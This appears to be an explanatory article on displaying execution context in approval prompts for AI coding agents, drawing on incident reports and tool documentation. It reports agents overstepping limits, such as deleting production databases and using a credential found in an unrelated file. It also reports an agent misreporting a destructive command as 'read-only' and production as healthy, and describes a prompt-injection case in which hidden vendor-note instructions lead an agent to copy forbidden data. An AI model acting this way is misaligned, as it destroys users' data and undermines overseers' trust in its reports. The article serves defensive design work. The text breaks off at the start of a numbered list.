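# Showing the working directory, program path, cloud account and other execution context when a person approves an AI agent's command

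## What does the text of a command leave out?

An AI agent is a large language model connected to tools that let it act on a computer, for example by reading files, searching the web or running commands. The most widely used agents write software, and include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor. They do much of their work through the shell, a text interface in which programmers start programs by typing the programs' names. A shell command can do nearly anything its user could do, including deleting a folder or taking down a company's website, so many agent products ask a person for permission before running one. The message asking for permission is the approval prompt, and the person who answers it is the reviewer.

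An approval prompt usually shows little besides the text of the command. But the same text can do different things depending on the folder it runs in, the account that is logged in and several other settings. A command's execution context is everything outside its text that changes what it does.

### From the model to the approval prompt

The model only produces text, some of it in the form of structured requests called tool calls. The program around the model, the harness, carries out each call and returns the result, and the model then produces either another call or a final answer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, notes that this loop can repeat hundreds of times in a session, all with the user's privileges. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code can run any command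 that its user could.

An agent's call to a shell tool can contain more than the command. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives the definition of Codex's shell tool, which has separate fields for the command, the directory to run it in and a time limit. Only the command is required. In Bolin's sample call, the command is `cat README.md`, which prints a file, and the directory that holds the file is in its own field. Nearly every software project has a README, so someone who sees only the command can't tell which one will be printed.

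When a call needs permission, the harness holds it back and sends a request to whichever program draws the user's screen. In the sequence that OpenAI's *Codex App Server* lays out, the request can carry the command, the directory and a reason, all of them optional. The person accepts or declines, and the harness then resumes the work or drops it. So what the harness has and what the reviewer sees can differ, and somebody designs the difference. Jack_Williams1, in *Cursor IDE terminal approval requests*, a post on Cursor's user forum, complained that approving commands felt unsafe without knowing which directory they would run in. The reply from Cursor's side was that every shell call already included the directory and the product simply didn't display it. (A later version does.)

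Many commands never reach a person for approval. Claude Code's Manual mode asks before running shell commands, but recent versions start in Auto mode, where a classifier checks most actions in the background and blocks risky ones instead of asking. Someone who answers approval prompts in Claude Code today has probably chosen to or works somewhere that requires it.

### One command, approved twice

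Kubernetes is software that runs applications across a group of machines, called a cluster, and `kubectl` is the command-line program that controls it. Engineers write text files, called manifests, that describe what the cluster should run. One manifest might describe a web server named `web`, and another a payment service. The command `kubectl delete -f .` reads the manifests in a directory and deletes all the objects they name from the cluster. The `-f` option specifies where the files are, and the dot means the directory the command is running in.

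That directory is the working directory, which a program uses as the starting point for any path that doesn't begin at the top of the disk. Kubernetes' *Organizing Cluster Access Using kubeconfig Files* states that file references on the `kubectl` command line are relative to the working directory. The dot therefore refers to different files depending on where the command runs.

The command also doesn't specify which cluster to delete the objects from. `kubectl` gets that from a configuration file of named entries called Kubernetes contexts. Each context pairs a cluster with a user and, optionally, a namespace (a compartment within the cluster), and `kubectl` uses the current context by default. Kubernetes' *Configure Access to Multiple Clusters* gives an example in which a developer switches contexts by running `kubectl config use-context exp-test`. The same `kubectl` commands that would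 have gone to the development cluster then go to the test cluster, under a different user's credentials. Because the setting is stored in a file, it persists, and a switch in one terminal window can also affect an agent working in another.

Suppose a developer runs an online shop and keeps two folders of Kubernetes manifests, one for a trial copy of the shop and one for the live shop. The manifests don't specify a namespace, so kubectl takes it from the current context. An agent proposes `kubectl delete -f .` in the morning, to clear away a finished test, and again in the afternoon, and the developer approves it both times. The command's text is the same each time, but the resources it deletes depend on the working directory and the Kubernetes context.

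| | Morning | Afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the approval prompt | `kubectl delete -f .` | `kubectl delete -f .` |
| Working directory | `/home/dev/shop/test` | `/home/dev/shop/live` |
| Objects in the manifests | `web` | `web`, `payments` |
| Kubernetes context | `test` | `production` |
| Effect | The trial copy of the website disappears | The real website and its payment service go down |

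The prompt's text is the same for both columns. There is also no second confirmation after approval, because according to Kubernetes' *kubectl delete*, `kubectl` waits for one only if the command includes the `--interactive` option, which this one doesn't.

Two values differ between the columns, and getting only one wrong is arguably worse than getting both wrong. If the agent runs the command in the test folder while the production cluster is active, `kubectl` reads the object's type and its name, `web`, from the test manifest, then finds a matching object in production and deletes it. A prompt that displayed only the directory would show `/home/dev/shop/test`, which would reassure the developer.

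An agent could include more of the execution context in the command itself, as in `kubectl --context=test delete -f /home/dev/shop/test`. This is an improvement and adds a few words. But the person approving the command still can't be sure which server it will reach, because `test` is only a label in the configuration file. The server's address is stored elsewhere in that file, and someone may have pointed the label at the wrong server.

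### The rest of the execution context

The working directory also matters outside Kubernetes. `rm -rf build` deletes the `build` folder and its contents in whatever directory the command runs. That folder might hold compiler output that can be recreated in a minute, or scripts somebody wrote by hand. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a Codex approval prompt containing a long one-line script that edits a file at `../foo`, where the two dots mean "one directory up". The script changed `/home/user/foo`, which a reviewer could work out only by knowing where the script would start.

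A command that uses a short name such as `kubectl` also leaves out which program will run, because the shell has to look the name up. GNU's *Command Search and Execution* explains that the Bash shell checks its own functions and built-in commands first, then searches a list of directories known as the PATH. It might find the official program, an old version somebody forgot to remove, or a wrapper script that a project installed under the same name. The program's full location, such as `/usr/local/bin/kubectl`, is the resolved value of the short name, meaning the final value after the lookup.

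PATH is an environment variable, a named piece of text that a program inherits from whatever started it. A typical session has dozens of these variables. Most are harmless, but some change what a command acts on. If KUBECONFIG is set, `kubectl` reads the configuration files listed there instead of the default one, so the same command run in the same working directory may act on a different cluster.

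The text of a command may also leave out which cloud account it will act on. The command-line tools of the large cloud providers can store credentials for several accounts, often as named profiles, and an environment variable or default setting can determine which one is used. `aws dynamodb delete-table --table-name orders` deletes the database table called `orders` in whichever Amazon account is active. A company that keeps its test and production systems in separate accounts may well have an `orders` table in both, because a test system is meant to resemble the real one.

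Even the command and the working directory together may not show what will be affected. HashiCorp's Terraform creates and removes servers and other infrastructure from written descriptions. To remove everything Terraform manages in the current working directory, HashiCorp tells users to run `terraform destroy`. But one directory can have several workspaces, each with a separate record of which real machines belong to it, and *Provisioning Infrastructure with Terraform* specifies that the command acts only on the selected workspace. HashiCorp's *Manage Workspaces Overview* gives a common reason for having more than one, which is to test changes on a parallel copy before changing production. The same command in the same directory can therefore remove either a throwaway copy or the production system, and a prompt showing the full command and directory would not tell the reviewer which. Terraform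 keeps the name of the selected workspace in a hidden subfolder, where a reviewer is unlikely to look.

The last part is the state of Git, a version-control program. Programmers use it to keep parallel lines of work, called branches, and to exchange them with copies of the project on other machines, called remotes. The command `git push --force` uploads a branch and overwrites what the remote had, but its text doesn't specify the branch or the remote. By default, according to the Git manual, the upload goes to the branch with the same name as the current one. Git uses the remote configured for the current branch, or one called `origin` if none is configured. A forced push is routine cleanup on a private branch, but on a shared branch it can erase a colleague's commits, as an example in the Git manual shows.

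Each of these values can be right or wrong independently of the others, and which ones matter depends on the command. The Git branch affects `kubectl delete -f .` only by determining which manifests are in the folder, and the cloud profile doesn't affect `rm -rf build` at all.

### Text, context and effects

A command's text, the context it runs in and its effects are distinct but easy to confuse. In the afternoon run, the text is `kubectl delete -f .`, the context is the live folder and the production cluster, and the effects are that `web` and `payments` are deleted and customers can no longer buy anything. An approval prompt could show any of these. Most complaints about approval prompts are about effects, and an accurate display of context would address only some of them.

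Zhong and colleagues give `python3 setup.py` as an example of a command that looks routine but is opaque. Approving it means approving whatever code the script contains. Even if the prompt showed the correct directory, the full path of the Python program and the active cloud account, the reviewer still wouldn't know what the script does. They also describe an agent that runs `cargo build`, an ordinary command for compiling a program, on a project with a malicious dependency. The dependency silently reads the user's private login key and alters the shell's configuration, even though the command runs in the right folder, with the right program and as the right user.

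The text of a command can also leave out relevant earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a user asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, `report.csv`, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted and the recipient is approved, but the action is forbidden because of where the file's contents came from several steps earlier. A list of directories and accounts would not show that.

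For files, a tool can show the user a command's effects instead of its context, at least after the command has run. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user has reviewed them, so the user judges what the command did rather than guessing from its text. Claude Code only saves a copy of each file before editing it, and Anthropic says these copies can't cover actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments. Neither method can undo the deletion of a production service, so the user has to stop it before the command runs. Some programs can preview their effects. `kubectl delete` has a `--dry-run` option, and Terraform can produce a plan of its changes before making them. But each program has to provide its own preview, and an arbitrary script doesn't have one.

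Showing the execution context has a fairly narrow purpose, which is to help a reviewer catch a command that would be fine somewhere else. The reviewer needs only one or two correct facts that exist before the command runs, such as the name of the active cluster, and doesn't have to analyze a script or reconstruct the session. Whether displaying these facts would prevent much harm depends on whether a tool can compute them reliably, which is harder when a command like `cd ../live && kubectl delete -f .` changes its own working directory halfway through. It also depends on whether the reviewer, who may be on the fortieth prompt of the day, reads the line, notices the word `production`, and refuses.

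## Has running a command in the wrong place caused real damage?

Yes, and this happened well before AI agents. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, deleted the company's live database while trying to empty a folder on its standby machine. In 2025 and 2026, developers reported similar losses from agents. Whether better approval prompts would have helped depends on whether a prompt appeared, which context value was wrong, and whether displaying that value would have exposed the mistake. Judged this way, the incidents support better prompts less strongly than the size of the losses might suggest.

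### GitLab's database

GitLab.com kept its users' data in a database on a primary machine, `db1.cluster.gitlab.com`, and a continuously updated copy on a secondary, `db2.cluster.gitlab.com`. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), a spike in load on that date made the copying fall so far behind that it stopped. To repair it, engineers had to empty the data directory on the secondary and copy everything from the primary again.

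One of them emptied the directory on `db2`, as intended, and started the copy. The copying program hung and printed nothing useful. The team then changed settings on `db1` and restarted its database, so they were now working on both machines. The program was waiting for the primary, `db1`, which is normal, but neither its documentation nor GitLab's explained this clearly. An engineer guessed that leftover files on `db2` were the obstacle and meant to delete its data directory again, but ran the command on `db1`. He stopped the deletion after a second or two, when only about 4.5 GB of roughly 300 GB remained, according to an earlier account by GitLab (2017).

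GitLab's site was down for about 18 hours and lost around six hours of changes, including roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. The code was on separate storage and survived. Working backups would have limited the loss, but a different context error had already disabled them. On the machine that ran the daily backup, GitLab's packaging selected version 9.2 of the backup program, `pg_dump`, for a version 9.6 database. The backups failed, and the mail server rejected the emails reporting the failures. GitLab recovered from a snapshot that an engineer happened to have taken six hours earlier for another purpose.

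The engineer's screen probably already showed the short hostname. GitLab kept its working notes in a public document, and *Database Incident* (zph, 2017) is a copy saved that night. The to-do list includes changing the shell prompt, the text a terminal prints before each command, to red for production and yellow for staging, a rehearsal copy of the live system. The next item is to show the full hostname to all users by default "instead of just 'db1'", which implies that the default prompt already contained the short name. This is a fairly safe inference, but neither document reproduces the engineer's terminal.

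If it's right, the engineer missed a passive cue, meaning information on the screen that he didn't have to respond to. He was also tired, or at least ready to stop. He had said earlier that he was about to sign off because it was getting late, and the notes mention growing frustration.

It isn't clear that the proposed changes would have prevented this mistake either. Both machines belonged to production, so both prompts would have been red. The full hostnames differ by only one character, just as the short ones do. They would distinguish production's `db1` from staging's, but nobody confused production with staging that night. A prompt containing the word `primary` or `secondary` would have shown the difference that mattered.

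### What 290 public reports can show

Zhong and colleagues gathered the largest collection of evidence on agents, 290 reports dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Users filed 205 of them as GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blog posts and a public database of security flaws. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They classed 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. They labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its output.

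Among the incidents and attacks, 42% involved harm outside the project the agent was working on, to system files, the user's other files or secrets such as passwords. This figure doesn't measure how often commands ran in the wrong place. In one report, a user asked an agent to find a file in the project and it searched the entire home directory, which it could have done from the right directory. The figure also leaves out harm from a command run in the wrong subfolder of the right project, because that harm is inside the project.

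Failed user review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, nobody reviewed the action because the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of the same reports, the approval prompt was uninformative, which in this study means that it displayed a command without its effects on files. The researchers argue that a long series of uninformative prompts pushes people to switch prompts off. That is plausible, but the counts can't show in how many of the 80 reports the user would have kept better prompts on.

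The study has no separate category for errors from running a command in the wrong place. Some may be among the 50 reports of an agent acting on too wide a scope or the 27 of an agent using a tool incorrectly. Public reports also can't show how often any kind of error occurs, because nobody knows how many commands agents ran harmlessly over the same two years, and people rarely file an issue about a deletion they stopped in time. The study concentrates on local files, but many of the worst losses from acting in the wrong place involve databases and cloud accounts, for which the evidence consists of reports of individual incidents.

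### Settings that pointed to production

In *I let Claude Code run --dangerously-skip-permissions on my production DB*, 강해수 describes a near miss in which an agent session ran migrations, which are scripted changes to a database's structure. The developer thought the session was using staging, but it had loaded `.env.production`, a settings file for the live system, instead of `.dev.vars`. This is the kind of mistake a better prompt could most easily catch. No data was lost, because the migration only added a column.

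The command ran in the wrong environment, and a prompt that named the live database would very likely have revealed the mistake. But the developer had turned prompts off, using the option in the post's title, so the name could not be shown.

Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, attributes a much larger loss to the same cause. A user asked an agent to change one field, but the settings file pointed to production, and the agent dropped 87 tables. Some database tools stop with a warning before such an operation, but their error messages also include the option that skips the warning, and Madden says the agent followed that suggestion. Madden works on Prisma, a database tool whose new version the article promotes, and reports the case second-hand without saying whether a person approved the command. If someone did, the name of the database would have been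 the most useful thing to show them.

The cluster mix-up in the online-shop example has also happened in practice. *My Script Deleted Staging* (2026) describes a cleanup script that relied on the default Kubernetes context and deleted the staging environment. Nothing in the account suggests that an agent was involved. Flux, a program that keeps a cluster matched to a description stored in Git, rebuilt everything in ten minutes. The script had no approval step at the time, and one that showed the cluster's name would probably have prevented the deletion.

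### When the directory and account looked right

In other incidents, the wrong value was one that few people would think to display. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online school DataTalks.Club, lost the school's course platform on 26 February 2026. He explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, written under the name alexeyondata, that he was using Claude Code and Terraform to set up a new website alongside the existing platform. Terraform's state file, its record of the real machines, was still on his old computer, so Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began to create it again.

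Grigorev stopped this and had the agent delete the duplicates. Meanwhile, he fetched an archive containing the old state file and told the agent about it. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, which replaced the nearly empty state file with the one that described production. It then suggested running `terraform destroy` as a simpler option than deleting the duplicates one by one. The command removed the production database, the network and the servers. Amazon's support staff found a hidden copy of the database and restored it 24 hours later.

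In the interview in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev says he had been running Claude Code in a mode that skips permission checks. He still read the agent's suggestion and agreed with it before the command ran, but he "wasn't aware the state had been swapped." A prompt showing the working directory and cloud account would have confirmed what he already believed, since both were the ones he expected. The text of the command was also unsurprising.

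A prompt would have exposed the error only if it had shown that the state file had changed since the last command, or listed what the file now contained. A list might have alerted him. Earlier that evening, he had noticed that Terraform was going to create around a hundred resources when he expected five or six, so he stopped it. He was slightly too late, because permission checks were off and the agent had already started.

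A deletion at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, involved a value that wasn't on the developer's machine. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (Crane) gives the founder's account. On 24 April 2026, an agent in Cursor was working on a staging task when it found mismatched credentials and decided to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent Railway a single request that deleted the production data and made the backups unavailable.

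Crane complains that Railway asked for no confirmation, but doesn't say whether Cursor displayed an approval prompt. If it did, the usual context would have been reassuring: a staging task, an ordinary program for sending web requests, and probably the right folder and branch. The request identified the volume only by a long code beginning `3d2c42fb`, so a tool would have had to query Railway to find out which environment the volume belonged to. Showing the developer's logged-in account could have been misleading, because the agent put the token it had found directly into the command.

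Crane also didn't know that the token, which he had created to manage web addresses, could delete volumes. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens were available but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. When Crane wrote his post, he feared the data was lost, but Railway recovered it.

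According to The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report, Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, interrupted one of the company's cloud services in December 2025 by deleting and recreating a system that customers used. Amazon disputes that AI was the cause and blames a misconfigured role, which is a named set of permissions. It told the newspaper that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Neither account establishes whether Kiro asked on this occasion. If Amazon is right, displaying the role's name might not have helped, since the engineer could have recognised the name and still been wrong about what the role allowed.

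### When the context would not have helped

Sometimes everybody knows that a command will touch production and misunderstands what the command does. Wisp, which makes publishing software, lost its production database this way and reconstructed the events in Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe*. A developer had left a settings file with full production credentials in a spare copy of the project. An agent working there ran this command:

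`npx prisma migrate diff --from-migrations prisma/migrations --to-url "$PROD" --shadow-database-url "$PROD"`

Prisma runs a `diff` using a shadow database, a disposable one that it erases and rebuilds as it works, so the command is less harmless than its name suggests. This command gave the production database as the shadow, so Prisma erased production. According to the session log, the agent described its plan as "Read-only checks only: no edits, no writes" and concluded afterwards that production was healthy. The first user to return to the empty system had a new account 72 seconds after the command ran.

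Wisp doesn't say whether anyone approved the command. A reviewer would have seen the word `PROD` in it twice, so a label with the name of the database would have added little. Someone who knew Prisma well might have been alarmed to see the same address for both databases, which Prisma's documentation warns against. Anyone else would have needed to know what `--shadow-database-url` does to see the danger. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) records another agent making the same mistake on 28 July 2026, on a personal project whose developer had deliberately given it access to production, and Prisma dropped all 22 tables.

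Mistakes in file paths can also cause damage that showing the working directory wouldn't prevent. Docker, which sells software for isolating programs, describes a case from November 2025 in which Claude Code accidentally created a folder named `~` and later tried to remove it with `rm -rf ~`. The shell interprets an unquoted `~` as the user's home directory, so the command targeted that instead, even from the right working directory. In *Agent wiped D*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user reports that misplaced quotation marks caused a command meant to delete one folder to delete an entire drive, losing about 80 GB.

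Approval prompts were on in at least one such case. Docker recounts a report by a user named Wolak, whose agent started deleting from the top of the disk and removed every file the user owned. Claude Code's permission system hadn't detected how the shell would expand the command before Wolak approved it. Showing the working directory wouldn't have revealed the problem, but showing the final list of paths to delete probably would have, because a person doesn't need to know the shell's rules to see that `/home/dev` shouldn't be deleted.

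### What people changed afterwards

Most of those affected relied on measures other than a more informative prompt to prevent a repeat. Railway now holds deletions made through its API for 48 hours so that customers can undo them, as it already did for deletions made on its website. Wisp's *How to Give Claude Code Production Access Without Destroying Your Database* mainly recommends a read-only database account, with the full credentials kept outside the agent's folder. GitLab planned to change its shell prompts, but it emphasized quick recovery at least as much.

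*My Script Deleted Staging* reports that the script now prints the cluster's machines and network address and waits for the user to type `yes`. It also compares the machines with the ones it expects and stops automatically if they differ. The author's scripts no longer use the default Kubernetes context.

Grigorev now reviews each Terraform plan and runs the commands himself. He also gave the new website its own Terraform project and protected the database against deletion. In the interview, he says that an agent doing development work should have no access to production, and that a larger team should use separate cloud accounts for development and production. He keeps everything in a single account because maintaining two is more work than he wants to take on alone.

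## How can a tool work out the context before a command runs?

To find these values, a tool can read the settings itself and apply the lookup rules from each program's manual, or it can run a query such as `kubectl config view`. A query is usually more reliable because the program applies its own rules, but it has to run with the same directory, variables and options as the real command. It also runs before anyone has approved anything. The Kubernetes documentation warns that a specially crafted configuration file can execute malicious code, so a tool that contacts a cluster to fill in an approval prompt could run that code before the prompt appears.

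### The working directory

The starting directory is easy to find because the harness has to start the shell in some directory. If the model filled in the directory field of its tool call, the command starts there. Otherwise it starts in the session's current directory, which may not be where the session began. A tool should therefore look up the directory again for each call. nikiforovall.blog's *If you find Claude Code struggle with working dir* describes sessions in which a `cd`, the command that changes directory, applied to every later command, and recommends a setting that prevents this.

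A `cd` inside the command affects everything after it. In `cd ../live && kubectl delete -f .`, the `&&` makes the shell run the deletion only if the `cd` succeeds. With a semicolon instead, the shell would run the deletion either way, so if `../live` didn't exist, `kubectl` would delete whatever the manifests in the original directory described. The tool therefore has to work out the target's path and check that it exists.

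A symbolic link is a folder entry that points to another location, so the path a shell records may differ from where the files are. Suppose `/home/dev/current` is a link to `/home/dev/shop/live`. A shell that enters the link records its location as `/home/dev/current`, but the canonical path, which is the path after following every link, is `/home/dev/shop/live`. A prompt that showed only `/home/dev/current` would not show that the command would run in the live folder.

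The tool needs both paths, because the shell and the programs it starts treat `..` differently. By default, `cd ..` in Bash drops the last name from the remembered path and moves to `/home/dev`. A program that opens `../notes.txt` from the same place gets `/home/dev/shop/notes.txt`, because the operating system follows the link first. Claude Code's file tools already check both paths. According to Anthropic, an allow rule applies only if the requested path and the file it leads to both match, while a deny rule applies if either matches.

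### The program file

If the command's name contains a slash, Bash treats it as a path and doesn't search for it. For a plain name like `kubectl`, the shell could find something else first in any of several places.

Aliases come before all of them, because the shell replaces an alias with longer text before it looks anything up. A developer might define `kubectl` as an alias for `kubectl --context=test`, so that every `kubectl` command they type goes to the test cluster. But GNU's *6.6 Aliases* specifies that Bash doesn't expand aliases in a non-interactive shell unless someone turns on an option, and harnesses commonly run commands in non-interactive shells. The agent's `kubectl` command could then go to a different cluster from the developer's, even though the text and the configuration file are the same.

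After aliases, Bash checks its functions and built-in commands, then a table of programs it has already found. According to GNU, it does a full search of the PATH only when the name isn't in this table. If someone installs a second `kubectl` in an earlier PATH directory while a shell is open, that shell may keep running the old one. A harness that starts a new shell for each command avoids this problem because the table starts out empty.

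`which kubectl` can give the wrong answer, although many programmers would use it to find the file. In Bash, `which` is a separate program that searches the PATH, so it generally doesn't detect the shell's functions. If a project's setup script has defined a function called `kubectl`, `which` still prints `/usr/local/bin/kubectl`, even though the shell will run the function. In an example on hynek.me, `which` finds nothing for an alias called `ll` that works when typed. Its behaviour also varies between systems. Stephane Chazelas points out on the Zsh mailing list that in most shells the command runs whatever program called `which` is in the PATH.

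*SC2230*, a page in the documentation for the shell script checker ShellCheck, recommends `command -v`, which uses the shell's own lookup. If the command is a function, `command -v` prints only its name, so a tool that gets back `kubectl` with no path should report a function and, ideally, show its definition.

Wrappers are programs that start other programs, such as `timeout` in `timeout 30 kubectl get pods`. Claude Code removes some wrappers from a command before matching it against permission rules, including `timeout`, `nice` and `nohup`, but keeps others, such as `npx` and `docker exec`. A similar division would suit a display of context, because `timeout` doesn't affect which cluster `kubectl` reaches, whereas `docker exec` runs its command inside a container with its own files, environment variables and programs.

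Other common wrappers need their own rules. `sudo` runs a command as another user, normally the administrator, and usually clears most environment variables, so `sudo kubectl` may read the administrator's configuration file instead of the developer's. `env` can set or clear variables before starting a program. It also does its own PATH search, so it skips any shell function with the same name. `npx` runs a program from a JavaScript package and can download the package if it isn't installed, so the program's file may not exist yet when the reviewer sees the prompt.

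### The Kubernetes cluster

Options in the command take priority over everything else `kubectl` reads. The rules that Kubernetes publishes, together with the usual rule for namespaces, come to this:

| Value | Option that sets it | Without the option |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | `--kubeconfig` | The files listed in KUBECONFIG, merged, or `~/.kube/config` if the variable doesn't exist |
| Kubernetes context | `--context` | The current context in the merged configuration |
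| Cluster | `--cluster` | The context's cluster |
| User | `--user` | The context's user |
| Namespace | `--namespace` | The context's namespace, or `default` if it has none |
| Server address | `--server` | The address in the cluster's entry |

A tool that applies the rules itself is most likely to make a mistake when merging files. When two files in KUBECONFIG set the same value, `kubectl` uses the one from the earlier file. It also keeps or discards named entries whole, so if both files have a user called `red-user`, it uses only the first file's entry and discards the second's, including any fields that the first one lacks. If cluster entries work the same way, putting a colleague's file at the front of the list can change which server `test` refers to, while the command and the context's name stay the same.

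The server address is better evidence of which cluster a command will reach than the name of the Kubernetes context. The name may not match the address because of merged kubeconfig files, a careless edit or a `--server` option in the command. `kubectl config view --minify` prints only the entries that the current context uses, including the address. If the command includes a `--kubeconfig` or `--context` option, the tool can add it to the query.

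An address doesn't always show which cluster a command will reach. Developers often connect through a tunnel, and the address is then something like `https://127.0.0.1:6443`, which refers to the local computer no matter where the tunnel leads. A configuration file can also send a cluster's traffic through a proxy. In such cases, a tool could compare the cluster's certificate with a list of known clusters. That takes some setup, and a raw certificate would mean nothing to a reviewer.

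### The cloud account

The command-line tool for Amazon Web Services (AWS) looks for credentials in a ten-step order of priority, which AWS documents. The order starts with command options and environment variables, continues through several kinds of stored login, and ends with credentials that a server rented from AWS can fetch for itself. If the credentials come from that last step, there may be no profile to display.

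An approval prompt that shows the name of the active profile, the obvious choice, can show the wrong account. Suppose the variable AWS_PROFILE contains `test`, but the environment also contains access keys for the production account, left over from an earlier task. According to AWS, keys in the environment override those in the profile that AWS_PROFILE names, so the command would act on production while the prompt showed `test`.

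Putting `--profile test` in the command has the opposite effect, because an explicitly provided profile cancels the keys in the environment, according to a comment in AWS's library code (Garnaat, 2012). So a tool can't treat the option and the variable as interchangeable.

A profile can also use another profile's credentials. In an AWS example, the `crossaccount` profile uses the `development` profile's keys to assume a role. The role may belong to a different account from the keys, so a tool that looks up the keys' owner could show the wrong account.

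A tool can avoid most of this reasoning by querying the cloud provider for the current identity. `aws sts get-caller-identity` sends a request with whatever credentials the AWS CLI has selected, and AWS returns the account number and the user or role. AWS's *GetCallerIdentity* states that the query requires no permissions and works even if an administrator has explicitly denied access to it. The query has to run with the same options and environment variables as the real command, or it may return a different identity.

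The query makes a network request. If a profile requires a second login factor, the query may also pause until the person enters a code. A profile can also name an external program that supplies credentials, and the query then runs that program. AWS calls this feature potentially dangerous and doesn't cache the program's output, so the program would run once for the approval prompt and again for the command.

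The query returns the account as a long number, which most reviewers won't recognise unless the tool has a list of account names. The query also doesn't return the region, the group of data centres that the command will act in. This matters because a company can have a table called `orders` in several regions of one account.

Google and Microsoft's tools follow a similar pattern, in which options override environment variables, and environment variables override stored settings.

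| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure (Microsoft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a command acts on | Account | Project | Subscription |
| Option | `--profile` | `--project` or `--configuration` | `--subscription` |
| Environment variables | AWS_PROFILE, AWS_ACCESS_KEY_ID | CLOUDSDK_CORE_PROJECT, CLOUDSDK_ACTIVE_CONFIG_NAME | AZURE_CONFIG_DIR |
| Stored setting | Default profile | Active configuration | Active subscription |
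| Query | `aws sts get-caller-identity` | `gcloud config list` | `az account show` |

Google Cloud's command-line tool groups its settings into named configurations. Google Cloud's *gcloud config* says that an environment variable can override any single setting, and Google Cloud's *gcloud topic configurations* says that a variable or an option can select a whole configuration for one command. An approval card that shows only the configuration's name could therefore mislead the person about which project the command will use.

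An Azure command uses the active subscription unless it includes `--subscription`, according to Microsoft's *How to manage Azure subscriptions with the Azure CLI*. Microsoft also says that `AZURE_CONFIG_DIR` changes the folder where the Azure CLI keeps its configuration, so a tool that always reads the default folder could report the wrong settings. The Google and Azure queries are fast because they report local settings, but unlike the AWS query, they don't confirm the identity with the provider.

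Some programs take the cloud account from their own configuration files. *Aws_caller_identity*, a post on HashiCorp's forum, includes a Terraform project whose files name two AWS profiles. Running it printed two different account numbers. An approval card that showed only one account would be wrong about at least part of that command, whatever the shell's environment contained.

### The Git branch and remote

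`git branch --show-current` prints the current branch. It prints nothing if the user has checked out a commit instead of a branch, and a tool should then report that no branch is checked out rather than show the last branch it detected.

Finding where a push will go takes more care. A branch usually has an upstream, the remote branch that Git compares it with and pulls from. Many shell prompts display the upstream, but a push may go somewhere else. Open-source contributors, for example, often pull from the official copy and push to a personal one. When the command doesn't name a remote, Git checks for a push remote set for that branch, then for a default push remote. If neither is set, it uses the branch's usual remote or `origin`.

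A Git remote's name, like a Kubernetes context's, is only a label. `git remote get-url --push origin` prints the address that `origin` pushes to, after applying any rewriting rules in the user's settings. A remote can have several push addresses, and `--all` lists them. For a forced push, the useful lines on the card are the local branch, the remote branch it will overwrite and the push address. `git push --dry-run` can supply more detail, such as whether the push would overwrite anything, but it contacts the remote and can run a script that the project has set to run before every push.

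### The environment diff

A session has too many environment variables to list in an approval prompt, but a tool can list just the ones that have changed. The program direnv is a good model. It loads a project's variables from a file called `.envrc` when the user enters the project's folder, and removes them when the user leaves. Each time, it prints one line listing the changes. In direnv's examples, `direnv export: +FOO` means that FOO is new, and `direnv export: ~PATH` means that PATH has changed. A minus sign marks a removed variable.

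To compare the old and new environments, direnv checks whether each variable in either one exists in the other with the same value. Its *env_diff.go* file distinguishes an empty variable from a missing one, because programs can treat the two differently. It also ignores variables that change all the time, such as PWD, which contains the working directory, and SHLVL, which counts nested shells.

An approval tool shouldn't copy direnv's list of ignored variables without checking it. The list includes every variable whose name starts with `BASH_FUNC_`, and Bash uses these variables to pass functions to the shells it starts. A function named `kubectl` would run instead of the program in the PATH, and the diff would omit it. Leaving out PWD is harmless because the working directory has its own line.

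To show what changed, a tool has to choose an earlier environment to compare with the present one. direnv's *cmd_export.go* uses the environment with direnv's own changes undone. When someone moves straight from one project to another, the summary therefore compares the new project's environment with the one outside both projects. If one project sets AWS_PROFILE to `test` and the other sets it to `production`, direnv prints `+AWS_PROFILE` for each.

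An agent tool could compare the current environment with the one at the start of the session or at the last command the reviewer approved. The start of the session seems better, because a reviewer who missed a change once would see it again. But neither baseline reveals a value that was wrong from the beginning. The developer whose session loaded `.env.production` instead of `.dev.vars` might have seen an empty diff all evening. So the tool should always show the few variables that select a target, such as KUBECONFIG and AWS_PROFILE, even if they haven't changed.

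Direnv's summary prints only the names of environment variables, which keeps passwords and other secrets off the screen. Anthropic also treats these variables as sensitive, so Claude Code asks before running a form of the `ps` command that could print them. But a name alone, such as `~AWS_PROFILE`, doesn't show whether the profile changed from production to test or from test to production. A tool could show values for a short list of variables that aren't secret and only names for the rest. For a database address, it could print the server and the database's name without the password.

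Some people evidently don't want the line at all, because direnv (2025) records a setting to hide it, added in March 2024.

### Commands with several parts

Agents often join several steps into one command, and an early step can change the context for a later one. A tool can handle many of these commands by reading the text in order and keeping track of the directory and variables as the shell would:

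1. Start with the directory and environment in which the harness will launch the shell.
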